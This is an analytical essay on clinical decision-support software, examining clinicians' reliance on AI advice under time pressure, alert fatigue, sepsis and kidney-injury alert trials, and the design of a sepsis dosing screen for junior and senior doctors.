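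The evidence for greater severity is weak. If we treat the 38 cases as independent, the 8.4-point difference has a standard error of about 6.2, so it could easily be due to chance. Counts of 19 and 19 are also too small to rule out a change in frequency. The experts never repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 estimates may have crossed the 25% line through ordinary variation between attempts. However, the 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so it understates how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement.

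The experiment provides better evidence that experts relied more on the advice when they were short of time. The team measured reliance with a variant of the influence measure from the London simulation that always lies between 0 (advice ignored) and 1 (advice fully adopted):

reliance = |final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

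Relying more on the AI under time pressure may have been sensible. An expert who has no time to study an image has good reason to give more weight to the AI's count, as long as it is usually more accurate than the expert's own quick estimate. Without AI, the countdown raised the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With AI, the average error rose only from 11.7 to 12.2, although the experiment did not establish that the AI reduced the effect of time pressure.

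The AI's estimate was always on the screen, so the experts could not save time by leaving the software closed. Rosbach and colleagues also note that pathologists' time pressure normally comes from the number of cases waiting, which a countdown may not reproduce. They report that in earlier experiments, people under time pressure relied more on automation in some tasks and less in others.

### Emergency doctors who stopped opening the software

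SHAKED is a decision support system for emergency departments, built from several large language models. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week study of SHAKED, published in *Nature Medicine*, that covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units of a busy hospital, only one of which had the software. Syfrah (2025) reproduces a trial registration, apparently for the same study, that lists an observational comparison between two wings of the emergency department at Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa, Israel.

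Doctors' use of the software fell from 68% to 30% over the study, although expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate and the researchers found no adverse events. The odds that a doctor would open the software fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83).

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a doctor opens the software for half of all patients at the start of a shift, the odds are 1. A 28% reduction over the next hour lowers the odds to 0.72, which means the doctor opens it for 42% of patients, a drop of 8 percentage points rather than 28. If the effect is the same every hour, the odds after eight hours are 0.72⁸, or about 0.07, and use has fallen to about 7%. Across the confidence interval, use after eight hours would be between 2% and 18%.

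Yesil attributes this decline to "shift fatigue", but the reported result is about hours on shift, and Yesil mentions no measurement of fatigue. Tiredness is a plausible cause, but later in a shift a doctor may also have more patients waiting, more unfinished tasks, or more patients whose treatment is already settled. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to measure fatigue, for example with a reaction-time test, and record how many patients each doctor was caring for. They could also compare doctors at different points in their shifts at the same time of day.

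Tiredness within a shift cannot easily explain the decline over four weeks either, because doctors normally rest between shifts. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned that the advice seldom changed what they did. The clinicians Zhang and colleagues interviewed had come to ignore their sepsis score for a similar reason.

Doctors still used SHAKED for some tasks. The odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations (odds ratio 2.98, 95% confidence interval 1.58 to 5.63). Yesil suggests that doctors saved it for the complex decisions in which it spared them the most mental effort. That would fit the model, in which a busy doctor opens the software only when the expected benefit is large. The software did not clearly save time overall. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations took 9.4 minutes less with the software, but that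 difference could be due to chance.

It is hard to tell whether patients were harmed when doctors stopped using the software. They were harmed only if its advice would have improved the doctor's decision. The share of clinically appropriate suggestions does not measure how often that was true, because the doctor might have done the same thing without the software.

A hospital could increase use of the advice by displaying every recommendation automatically, but this would add to the messages that doctors already dismiss, and doctors who now leave the advice unread might start following it without checking it. A dosing system could instead display its advice automatically only for the decisions where doctors most often seek its help, along with the few measurements they need to check it.

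### Reading a scan twice

Doctors also have to consider how a decision would look in court. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes an experiment in which 282 adults acted as jurors in an imaginary malpractice case. In the case, an AI correctly flagged the brain scan of a patient with signs of a stroke as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse and caused permanent brain damage.

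Some participants read that the radiologist had examined the scan once, already knowing that the AI had flagged it, and 106 of these 142 (about 75%) sided with the patient. The others read that the radiologist had examined it first without the AI and then again with its result, and had reached the same conclusion both times. In this group, 74 of 140 (53%) sided with the patient. The difference of about 22 percentage points has a standard error of less than six, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

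The patient suffered the same injury in both versions, and the second reading did not correct the mistake, so participants were evidently responding to how the radiologist had worked. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, the researchers acknowledge that a double read may take longer but expect it, in theory, to improve accuracy by reducing automation bias. Their experiment with jurors could not test this.

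If a second reading adds three minutes per scan, a radiologist who reads 40 scans in a shift needs two extra hours. Legal protection gives the radiologist a reason to spend that time even when the check is unlikely to help the patient. Under pressure, the second reading could become a formality that seldom catches an error, though it still protects the doctor in court.

The results may also give doctors a reason to avoid the software. AJMC reports that participants sided with the patient about as often after a double read as when the radiologist used no AI. A doctor who doesn't use the software might therefore look less negligent than one who uses it, looks once and overrules correct advice. For an overloaded doctor with no time for a second look, not using the software would then be both quicker and legally safer.

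Real court cases might turn out differently, since these participants judged a single hypothetical case. It is also unclear whether a double read would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too. For sepsis dosing, the nearest equivalent to a double read is recording a plan before seeing the AI's recommendation, which also takes time. The recorded plan would be evidence of independent judgement, but jurors might see it differently from a second reading of a scan. Experts can usually agree afterwards that a scan shows bleeding, but they often disagree about the right dose.

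## Why do clinicians ignore alerts, and which alerts help?

Suppose a hospital's software checks 1,000 patients for sepsis, and 20 of them have it. The software flags 80% of the patients with sepsis (its *sensitivity*) and doesn't flag 90% of the others (its *specificity*). It therefore raises 16 true alerts, and 98 false ones among the 980 patients without sepsis. Only 16 of the 114 alerts, or 14%, are correct.

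This share is called the positive predictive value, or PPV. If p is the share of patients who have sepsis, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, then

PPV = s p / (s p + (1 − c)(1 − p))

When few patients have the condition, most alerts come from the large group without it. In this example, raising the sensitivity to 100% would lift the PPV only to 17%, but raising the specificity to 95% would lift it to 25%. In a unit where a fifth of patients have sepsis, 67% of the original software's alerts would be correct. An alert that is useful in intensive care can therefore be a nuisance on an ordinary ward.

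### When it is reasonable to ignore an alert

A true alert helps only if the doctor didn't already suspect the problem. If doctors already suspect sepsis in 12 of the 16 patients with true alerts, they learn something new from only four of the 114 alerts, or about one in 28. If each alert takes three minutes to assess, doctors spend almost an hour and a half for each patient they would otherwise have missed. Most hospitals would accept that. But if each alert appears five times and doctors assess it every time, they spend more than seven hours per patient. A doctor who assesses the first alert and dismisses the repeats is being sensible, as long as the patient's condition has not changed.

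Ignoring alerts becomes a problem when doctors stop looking at the first alert too. People tend to respond to an alarm about as often as it is worth responding to, which psychologists call probability matching. If doctors responded to 14% of these alerts without being able to tell which were true, they would act on about two of the 16 true ones.

The share of alerts that clinicians override does not measure harm, though hospitals often judge alerts by it. Suppose two wards each receive the 114 alerts. Doctors on the first ward override all 98 false alerts and act on the 16 true ones, so their override rate is 86% and no patient with a true alert goes untreated. Doctors on the second ward override only 57 alerts, or 50%, but ten of those are true, so their ward is more dangerous despite its lower override rate. To measure harm, someone has to review which alerts the doctors overrode.

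### Too many alerts, or alerts that have grown familiar

Alert fatigue has two common explanations. One is overload, in which clinicians get more messages than they can sort through, many of them uninformative. The other is desensitisation, in which any alert loses its effect as people get used to it. Hospitals should send fewer and better alerts if the cause is overload, but retire old alerts or change how they look if it is desensitisation.

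*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations. The study used records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 112 primary care clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) at health centres in and around New York City. In that time, the software displayed about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

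Each additional reminder that clinicians received per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate. Repeated reminders also seemed to reduce acceptance. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, which the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Each additional five percentage points in a clinician's share of repeats was associated with a 10% lower acceptance rate.

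These figures suggest that clinicians have limited attention for reminders. The typical clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit and accepted about 19% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With one more reminder per visit and a 30% lower acceptance rate, the clinician would accept about 14% of 4.2, which is again about 0.6. An extra reminder may therefore displace another without increasing recommended care. But the study compared different clinicians and did not change how many reminders anyone received, so other differences between them could explain part of the pattern.

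The number of patients or visits a clinician had per year made no difference. That number is a poor measure of time pressure, because a part-time clinician with few visits a year can be just as rushed in each one. The records did not cover interruptions or time pressure.

Ancker and colleagues found no support for desensitisation. They followed six new reminders, and only one, for flu vaccination, showed an early peak and then a decline. By late in the flu season, many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. However, six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation. The paper also cites an earlier study in which responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

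Whether clinicians read an alert also depends on when it appears. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, reports that clinicians quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. One participant felt no fatigue because the existing alerts were so poor that staff did not rely on them. A lack of complaints about alerts may therefore mean that staff have stopped reading them.

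### Sepsis alerts at American hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model is part of an electronic record system that hundreds of US hospitals use. It predicts sepsis but does not recommend treatments. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested its first version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 12%. The alert identified a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly in only 183 of the 6,971 stays, or one in 38.

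Epic had reported much better performance. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used billing codes to define when sepsis begins, which the researchers did not. Timing matters because the first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could flag a patient because a doctor had already started treatment. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that the model's score for identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. At one large health system, staff acknowledged 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

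Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four US health systems. It outperformed the first version at every site. At an alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the PPV was between 13% and 26%. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The threshold needed to do this ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few. In August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the first.

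A model can look good in a report and still annoy its users if the report counts errors per patient rather than per prediction. A patient-level analysis takes each patient's highest score before sepsis begins, so a patient with ten false alerts counts as one error, even though staff have to deal with all ten. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on the second version of Epic's model. The PPV was 14.5% per patient but only 4% per prediction.

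TREWS, a sepsis warning system from Johns Hopkins, had better results with clinicians. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that it raised 31,591 alerts over 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. At one hospital, the developers responded to staff feedback by making the system wait for a sign of organ damage before alerting. Such a delay reduces false alerts but gives clinicians less early warning. The 38% is not directly comparable with Epic's PPV, because it depends on clinicians' judgement, which the alert may have influenced.

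In a study of TREWS by Adams and colleagues (2022), patients with sepsis whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a later review, gives the adjusted difference as 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). Another review, *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis*, cites a companion study by Henry and colleagues in which patients received antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner. The 2026 commentary calls the mortality study a trial, but the study did not randomly assign clinicians to respond quickly or slowly. Wards that confirm alerts quickly may also have more nurses and give better care in general. The study therefore links prompt confirmation to lower mortality but does not show that the alert saved lives.

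### Alerts that changed care and may have caused harm

A trial of alerts for acute kidney injury gave a worrying result. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that causes no symptoms, and doctors often miss it. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), software at six US hospitals randomly assigned 6,030 patients with the condition to usual care or usual care with alerts. The alert appeared whenever a clinician opened the patient's chart, and it linked to a list of low-risk tests. After the clinician agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis, the software hid the alert from that clinician for 48 hours.

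Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without had died, started dialysis or developed more severe kidney injury. This difference could easily be due to chance. But in the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients, 59 patients with alerts died (15.6%), compared with 33 without (8.6%). In the four teaching hospitals, deaths were slightly less common with alerts, though that difference could also be due to chance.

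The researchers had planned to compare hospitals but grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be divided into two groups in 31 ways, which gives many chances to find a striking difference. The p-value for the difference in the alerts' effect on deaths between teaching and non-teaching hospitals was 0.001. Multiplying it by 31, a crude correction for all the possible groupings, still gives only about 0.03. Chance is therefore a possible explanation but not a very convincing one.

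No one knows how the alerts could have caused these deaths. Across all six hospitals, 38.4% of patients with alerts received an order for intravenous fluids within 24 hours, compared with 34.8% of those without, although the alert's list of tests did not include fluids. The measured changes in care did not seem to explain the deaths. Wilson asked in Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021) whether doctors were giving too much fluid or getting distracted, but said there was no "one clear culprit". Acute kidney injury has many causes and, according to the trial report, no proven treatment that suits them all, so a doctor who receives an alert must still work out what to do.

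Later evidence on kidney alerts has been mixed. Chen, Lee and colleagues combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (2024). They found no reduction in mortality but less worsening of the kidney injury. Clinicians with alerts also called in kidney specialists and started dialysis more often. The results seem to depend heavily on study design. According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a 2024 trial report, seven of ten earlier non-randomised studies found better outcomes, while three randomised trials were less favourable and suggested possible harm in some groups. Hospitals often introduce alerts together with staff training and other improvements, so comparing patients before and after cannot isolate the effect of the alerts.

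The largest randomised test of sepsis alerts is the SCREEN trial (Arabi and colleagues, 2024), which ran at five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. Critical Care Reviews gives a detailed summary. The software raised an alert when a patient had at least two of three warning signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. At first, the alerts ran silently on every ward. Groups of wards then switched to visible alerts in random order until all had them, which is called a stepped-wedge design.

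Among 60,055 patients, 3.2% died in hospital within 90 days with visible alerts and 3.1% without them. But after adjustment for the time period and differences between wards, the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts (relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93). The headline of HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) is based on the adjusted result.

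The adjustment is necessary because patients with visible alerts were admitted later on average, and the pandemic had changed who was in hospital. At admission, 11.8% of patients with visible alerts had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of the others. Equal mortality in a sicker group could mean that the alerts helped, but the entire estimated benefit then depends on whether the statistical model correctly separated the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic.

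After the same kind of adjustment, alerts were also linked to higher odds of an emergency call for collapse (odds ratio 1.24), of starting dialysis or similar kidney treatment (1.20), and of infection with *Clostridioides difficile* (1.30), a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on. If the adjusted fall in deaths is credible, there is no obvious reason to dismiss these increases. Among patients who triggered an alert, 81% received new antibiotics on wards with visible alerts and 72% on the others, which might account for some of the bowel infections.

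Other sepsis studies are more favourable. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 review, pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. Given how the kidney studies turned out, that estimate is somewhat doubtful wherever it rests on non-randomised comparisons. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) describes a randomised trial at one Thai centre in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under standard care. Faster antibiotics could plausibly improve survival, but faster treatment alone doesn't show that survival improved.

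### Graded alerts in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of software that advises on treatment as well as diagnosis. The trial took place in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. As a clinical officer filled in the patient's record, a large language model, GPT-4o, automatically checked the entries. It displayed green for no problems, yellow for minor ones and red for critical ones, along with its advice. The officer could accept, change or ignore the advice.

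Clinical officers provide much of Kenya's primary care, often without a senior colleague to consult. They have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine and are not physicians. They may need advice more than physicians do and may respond to it differently. In the New York study, nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept drug warnings, although both groups accepted fewer than 1%.

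The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the AI and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failure within 14 days occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. It included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, a missed diagnosis and death. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the difference was not statistically significant. The raw rate was higher with AI while the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the other group's. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer treatment failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

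Reviewers who compared the records judged that officers with AI wrote more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. The software let officers copy its suggestions into the record, which makes this weaker evidence that care improved. Antibiotic prescribing for patients with fever, for example, did not change significantly.

A panel of family physicians examined 1,000 red alerts. They considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and did not follow it in 232. The panel judged 716 of these responses unjustified.

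Even if all 232 refusals were unjustified, the panel must also have objected to at least 484 responses in which the officer followed some or all of the advice. At most 195 of those were cases of full compliance, so in at least 289 the officer followed only part of the advice. Since the advice was nearly always sound, many of these officers had probably left out something important. A hospital that counts every partly accepted alert as a success would miss this kind of under-reliance.

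But partial acceptance can be justified. The intensive-care clinicians who "negotiated" with the AI Clinician's doses could explain why. The Kenyan panel judged the officers' decisions from written records, which may have left out an officer's reasons, such as a patient being unable to afford a test.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Researchers have individually tested few of the usual remedies for alert fatigue. The 2026 review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* found only single-site studies showing that sorting alerts into severity tiers and using software that learns which alerts to suppress are feasible. The evidence for five remedies varies considerably in strength.

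| Remedy | Most relevant evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attaching an action | Two randomised trials in which alerts changed what clinicians ordered | Mixed effects on patients |
| Fewer interruptions | Pharmacists overrode 86% of alerts, down from 93%, after their hospital removed irrelevant ones | No measure of harm to patients |
| Suppressing repeats | Clinicians with fewer repeats accepted more reminders | No experiment that changed the number of repeats |
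| Routing to another team member | SCREEN alerted both nurses and physicians, and over 70% acknowledged the alerts | No comparison with alerts to physicians alone |
| Severity tiers | Kenyan officers at least partly followed 77% of red alerts | No comparison with alerts without tiers |

Attaching an action to an alert has the strongest evidence that it can change care, but making an action convenient increases unhelpful actions as easily as helpful ones. SCREEN's alerts led staff through an assessment and recommended steps such as a blood test for lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen. Among patients who triggered an alert, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours on wards with visible alerts, compared with 6.8% on the other wards. The kidney alert offered tests, and staff ordered slightly more of them, with no overall benefit for patients.

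Suppressing repeated alerts takes little effort, and the first to suppress are those the clinician has already overridden. Ancker and colleagues found that when clinicians had overridden a drug warning once, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for that patient. When they had accepted the warning the first time, they overrode only 58% of the repeats. Software could therefore stop showing a warning after a considered override and show it again only when something relevant changes, such as the dose or the patient's kidney function.

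Silencing alerts for a fixed period is cruder. In the 2026 validation of Epic's model, Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing alerts for eight hours after each one would greatly reduce their number but would not make the remaining ones more accurate. It could also hide a real deterioration during those eight hours. The kidney trial suppressed alerts for 48 hours after a response, and the alerts still were not beneficial.

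Routing alerts to a nurse first can improve the accuracy of those that reach a doctor. Suppose a nurse checks each of the 114 sepsis alerts at the bedside, dismisses 80% of the false ones and passes on 90% of the true ones. The doctor then receives about 34 alerts, of which 14 are true, so the PPV rises from 14% to about 42%. This screening would miss one or two true cases and, at three minutes an alert, take almost six hours of nursing time. If nurses are as overloaded as doctors, it only shifts the burden from one group to the other. Sending the same alert to everybody doesn't solve the problem either. In the kidney trial, alerts for a typical patient could reach seven clinicians, each of whom might assume that another was dealing with it.

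Severity tiers help only if the top tier stays small and reliable. If a hospital marks 40 of its 114 sepsis alerts red and these include 12 of the 16 true ones, 30% of red alerts are true, compared with 14% of all alerts. But the other four true alerts are now in a lower tier, which doctors are allowed to check later or ignore.

These lessons matter even more for a learned treatment policy, because it can produce advice at every time step. In a 12-hour shift, a doctor with 12 patients would receive 36 recommendations with four-hour steps and 144 with hourly steps. Making the advice available only on request would avoid the interruptions, but doctors might stop looking at it, as the emergency doctors did when they stopped opening SHAKED. A dosing system could keep routine recommendations on the patient's chart and interrupt only when the doctor's order looks much worse than the alternative.

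The hospital would still struggle to say how many of those interruptions were right, since sepsis has no agreed correct dose. The hazard definitions from the 2022 safety analysis make the alerts easier to count, but there would still be many. In those records, an alert for untreated low blood pressure alone would have fired more than 15,000 times. If a doctor has a good reason to withhold treatment, the system could let them record it once and then stay silent until the pressure falls further. This would spare both that doctor and the next one on shift from answering the same alert repeatedly.

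## How can one system serve both a novice and an overloaded senior?

The junior doctor needs help noticing that a recommended dose might be wrong, while the senior doctor can usually recognise a wrong dose but has to find it among many that are right. Both need the same few facts about the patient, so one screen could serve both if neither can miss them. The evidence suggests six elements for such a screen.

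| Element | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Dose limits that every user must confirm before passing | Hazard definitions checked against old records | Inferred |
| A one-line recommendation with the key facts | Physicians improved on poor single recommendations | Tested with clinicians, but without the added facts |
| Further detail on request | Online participants often left optional advice unopened | Tested with others |
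| A notice when the patient is unlike the training data | A sepsis model did worse in complex cases | Inferred |
| A one-step route to a senior | Physicians in a simulation said when they wanted another opinion | Inferred |
| The doctor's plan first, and no pre-filled dose | Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance in an online nutrition task | Tested with others |

Good results for single elements would not guarantee a good combination, because every notice and confirmation competes for the same attention.

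### How the elements work

The dose limits can start from the four hazards that Festor and colleagues defined in 2022. If an order matches one, the screen shows the hazard and the doctor must enter a reason, whatever their rank. The doctor can still place the order, because a few patients need unusual doses. Clinicians' own decisions matched one of the hazards 2.2% of the time, so a doctor who makes 144 hourly decisions in a shift would have to give a reason for about three. But the vasopressor limit applies only when mean arterial pressure is above 95 mmHg, so it would not catch a tenfold typing error for a patient with low pressure. The system therefore also needs a limit on how far a dose can change in one step.

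The case for a single recommendation comes from the experiment on complex sepsis cases. Sivaraman and colleagues placed the possible treatments on a grid of fluid and vasopressor levels and counted how often physicians chose a neighbouring plan, one step away from the recommended one. When the recommendation was good, they did so in 21.3% of decisions, compared with 48.7% without AI. When it was poor, they did so in 38.8%, compared with 25.5% without AI, although that increase could be due to chance. With poor advice, neighbouring plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away. An order form should therefore make it as easy to adjust the recommended dose as to accept it.

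Detail on request suits people who want it. In interviews for *From Tool to Agent* (2026), expert workers asked for brief signals that could quickly support or challenge their own judgement. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a Brussels hospital that appears only when a user opens it. In five months, 1,028 people used it, mostly to find and summarise information. But not everyone opens optional help. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), online participants could click a button to see advice. People who enjoy demanding thinking did so 52% of the time, and the others 21%. Any fact that could overturn the recommendation therefore belongs in the recommendation line itself.

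For the notice about unfamiliar patients, counting similar cases is not enough. Software that looks for the 100 most similar past patients will find 100 for anybody, however different they are. It also has to measure how similar they are, for example with the average distance

D(x) = (1/k) Σ_i d(x, x_i)

Here x is the patient's recorded condition, x_1 to x_k are the k most similar past patients, and d is the difference between two records. The notice could appear when D(x) is larger than it was for 95% of past patients. About 5% of ordinary patients would then trigger it, so a doctor with 12 patients would have a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of seeing at least one notice.

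A notice based on distance alone would miss some difficult cases. In Sivaraman's evaluation, the model's advantage over clinicians was 4.83 points smaller in patients whose viable treatments varied widely than in other patients (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 8.11). The notice should therefore also appear when a patient's viable treatments vary widely.

Leaving the dose blank also creates a risk, because doctors have to type a number and tired doctors mistype. The limit on sudden changes would catch the worst errors, and the form should use the same units as the pump.

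### Three in the morning

Suppose an 80-kilogram man has pneumonia and sepsis. By 3 a.m. he has received 2.5 litres of fluid, slightly more than the traditional minimum of 30 millilitres per kilogram described in *Artificial intelligence in health care*. He is also receiving noradrenaline at 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute. His mean arterial pressure has dropped to 57 mmHg, and the software recommends doubling the noradrenaline to 0.20.

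He has started bleeding from a stomach ulcer, but nobody knows. The nurse has noticed a dark stool, but the policy's data do not include it. More noradrenaline would raise his blood pressure for a while but leave the bleeding untreated.

The junior doctor's screen first shows the measurements and a field for her plan, where she enters noradrenaline 0.15. The recommendation then appears in one line: noradrenaline 0.20 for the next hour, pressure 57 and falling, 2.5 litres given, haemoglobin last measured nine hours ago. A button next to it sends the case to the senior on call.

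None of the safeguards is triggered, because a dose of 0.20 is ordinary and the man's record resembles those of many other patients with sepsis. The notice depends on unusual data, which his bleeding has not yet produced.

The recommendation gives the junior little reason to call, because it matches her own plan. The nurse's remark gives her one, since sepsis does not explain a dark stool. The old haemoglobin result might also prompt her to repeat the test. If the hospital has agreed that an unexplained finding always justifies a call, she does not have to wonder whether hers is important enough.

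She could still order 0.20, see the pressure rise to 66, and take the rise as proof that the software was right. Or she might call but begin with the recommended dose, so that a sleepy senior approves it without hearing about the stool. The button's message should therefore start with her question and her bedside findings, and end with the recommendation.

### Twelve decisions in ten minutes

Suppose she orders 0.20 and does not call. By eight o'clock the man needs 0.30, and the senior has ten minutes to review the overnight decisions for him and 11 other patients, or 50 seconds per patient. Physicians in the complex-case experiment took a median of 106 seconds per decision, and at that pace 12 decisions would take 21 minutes. The senior cannot examine all 12 properly, even though reviewing a decision should be faster than making one and most patients are simpler than those in the experiment.

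If the senior spends 20 seconds on each of nine patients, seven minutes remain for the other three, or 140 seconds each. The safety of the round then depends on how the software picks those three.

The senior's list would work better if it ranked patients by their response to treatment as well as by confirmed hazards, unfamiliarity notices and large gaps between the junior's plan and the recommendation. The bleeding man has none of the last three, so a list based on those alone would lead the senior to give him 20 seconds. His noradrenaline dose has tripled in five hours, which would move him near the top and give him 140 seconds. The senior would see the same line as the junior, followed by the later doses and the haemoglobin result, now 14 hours old. In that time, the senior would have a fair chance of asking why nobody repeated the test.

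The record shows that the junior first planned 0.15 and switched to 0.20 after seeing the software's advice. The junior's agreement with the software therefore doesn't independently confirm that 0.20 was right, though it might also reassure the senior.

### Should the screen differ by user?

Junior and senior clinicians use the same software differently. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) studied nine senior and seven junior clinicians who assessed risks in kidney disease and pregnancy. The software charted each patient's predicted risk over time and let users open the measurements behind it, but did not recommend treatment. Juniors mostly used it to organise their analysis. Seniors explored the data more, often to challenge the software's reasoning, and took slightly longer.

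Zhu and colleagues also cite research by Calisto and colleagues in which juniors benefited from assertive advice while experts preferred suggestions. But if a hospital worded advice more assertively for juniors than for experts, wrong advice could mislead juniors even more, and they were already the most easily misled group in the mammography and aneurysm experiments. Zhu's own results also support giving both groups the same screen, because each group used it in its own way. Their workload fell and confidence rose, although accuracy stayed about the same.

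Buçinca and colleagues went further and used reinforcement learning to decide what help each person should get. In a later manuscript, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, they argue that no single form of help is likely to be best for every person, decision and goal. Harvard's engineering school reports that the study has since appeared in *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction*.

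Participants chose the better of two exercise programmes for an imaginary person. For each choice, the software could give no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. It based this decision on the topic, the participant's knowledge, their enjoyment of demanding thinking, and whether the AI was right. The reward was

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

Here p is 1 if the participant answers correctly now, d is 1 if they later answer a similar question correctly without help, and λ is the weight on learning. The team collected data from 142 people, trained policies with Q-learning, and tested them on 316 and then 964 others.

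With λ = 0, the policy optimized only for immediate accuracy. In both experiments, its users were more accurate than people who always saw a recommendation with an explanation. In the first experiment, participants who enjoyed demanding thinking were right 59% of the time alone and 75% of the time with this adaptive help. The AI alone was right 71.4% of the time.

Harvard SEAS describes one of the software's inputs as the AI's confidence, but in the experiments that input showed whether the AI's answer was correct. No hospital has that information, and these results depend on it. The accuracy policy worked largely by withholding help when the AI was wrong. Since there were only two programmes to choose from, the software could have recommended the other one in those cases and been right every time.

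A sepsis system would have to predict when its advice was wrong. Even if it detected wrong recommendations as accurately as the alert in the earlier example detected sepsis, it would withhold 98 correct recommendations for every 16 wrong ones.

The experiments also offer less support for tailoring help to the person than the paper's title suggests. Enjoyment of demanding thinking made a significant difference to the policies that aimed at learning, but not to those that aimed at accuracy. The learning policy beat the accuracy policy on later unaided questions only among people who enjoyed such thinking less, and only in the first experiment. *Learning personalized decision support policies* introduces Modiste, a tool that learns which form of help suits each new user. Its developers tested it on vision and language tasks and tried to identify settings where personalisation should help.

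Rank would be an even cruder basis for tailoring, because a senior doctor from another specialty may seldom choose sepsis doses. It is easy for hospital software to obtain, though, and the Brussels assistant already receives each user's role. Buçinca's software instead estimated knowledge from earlier answers that experts had marked right or wrong, but such answers rarely exist for sepsis dosing.

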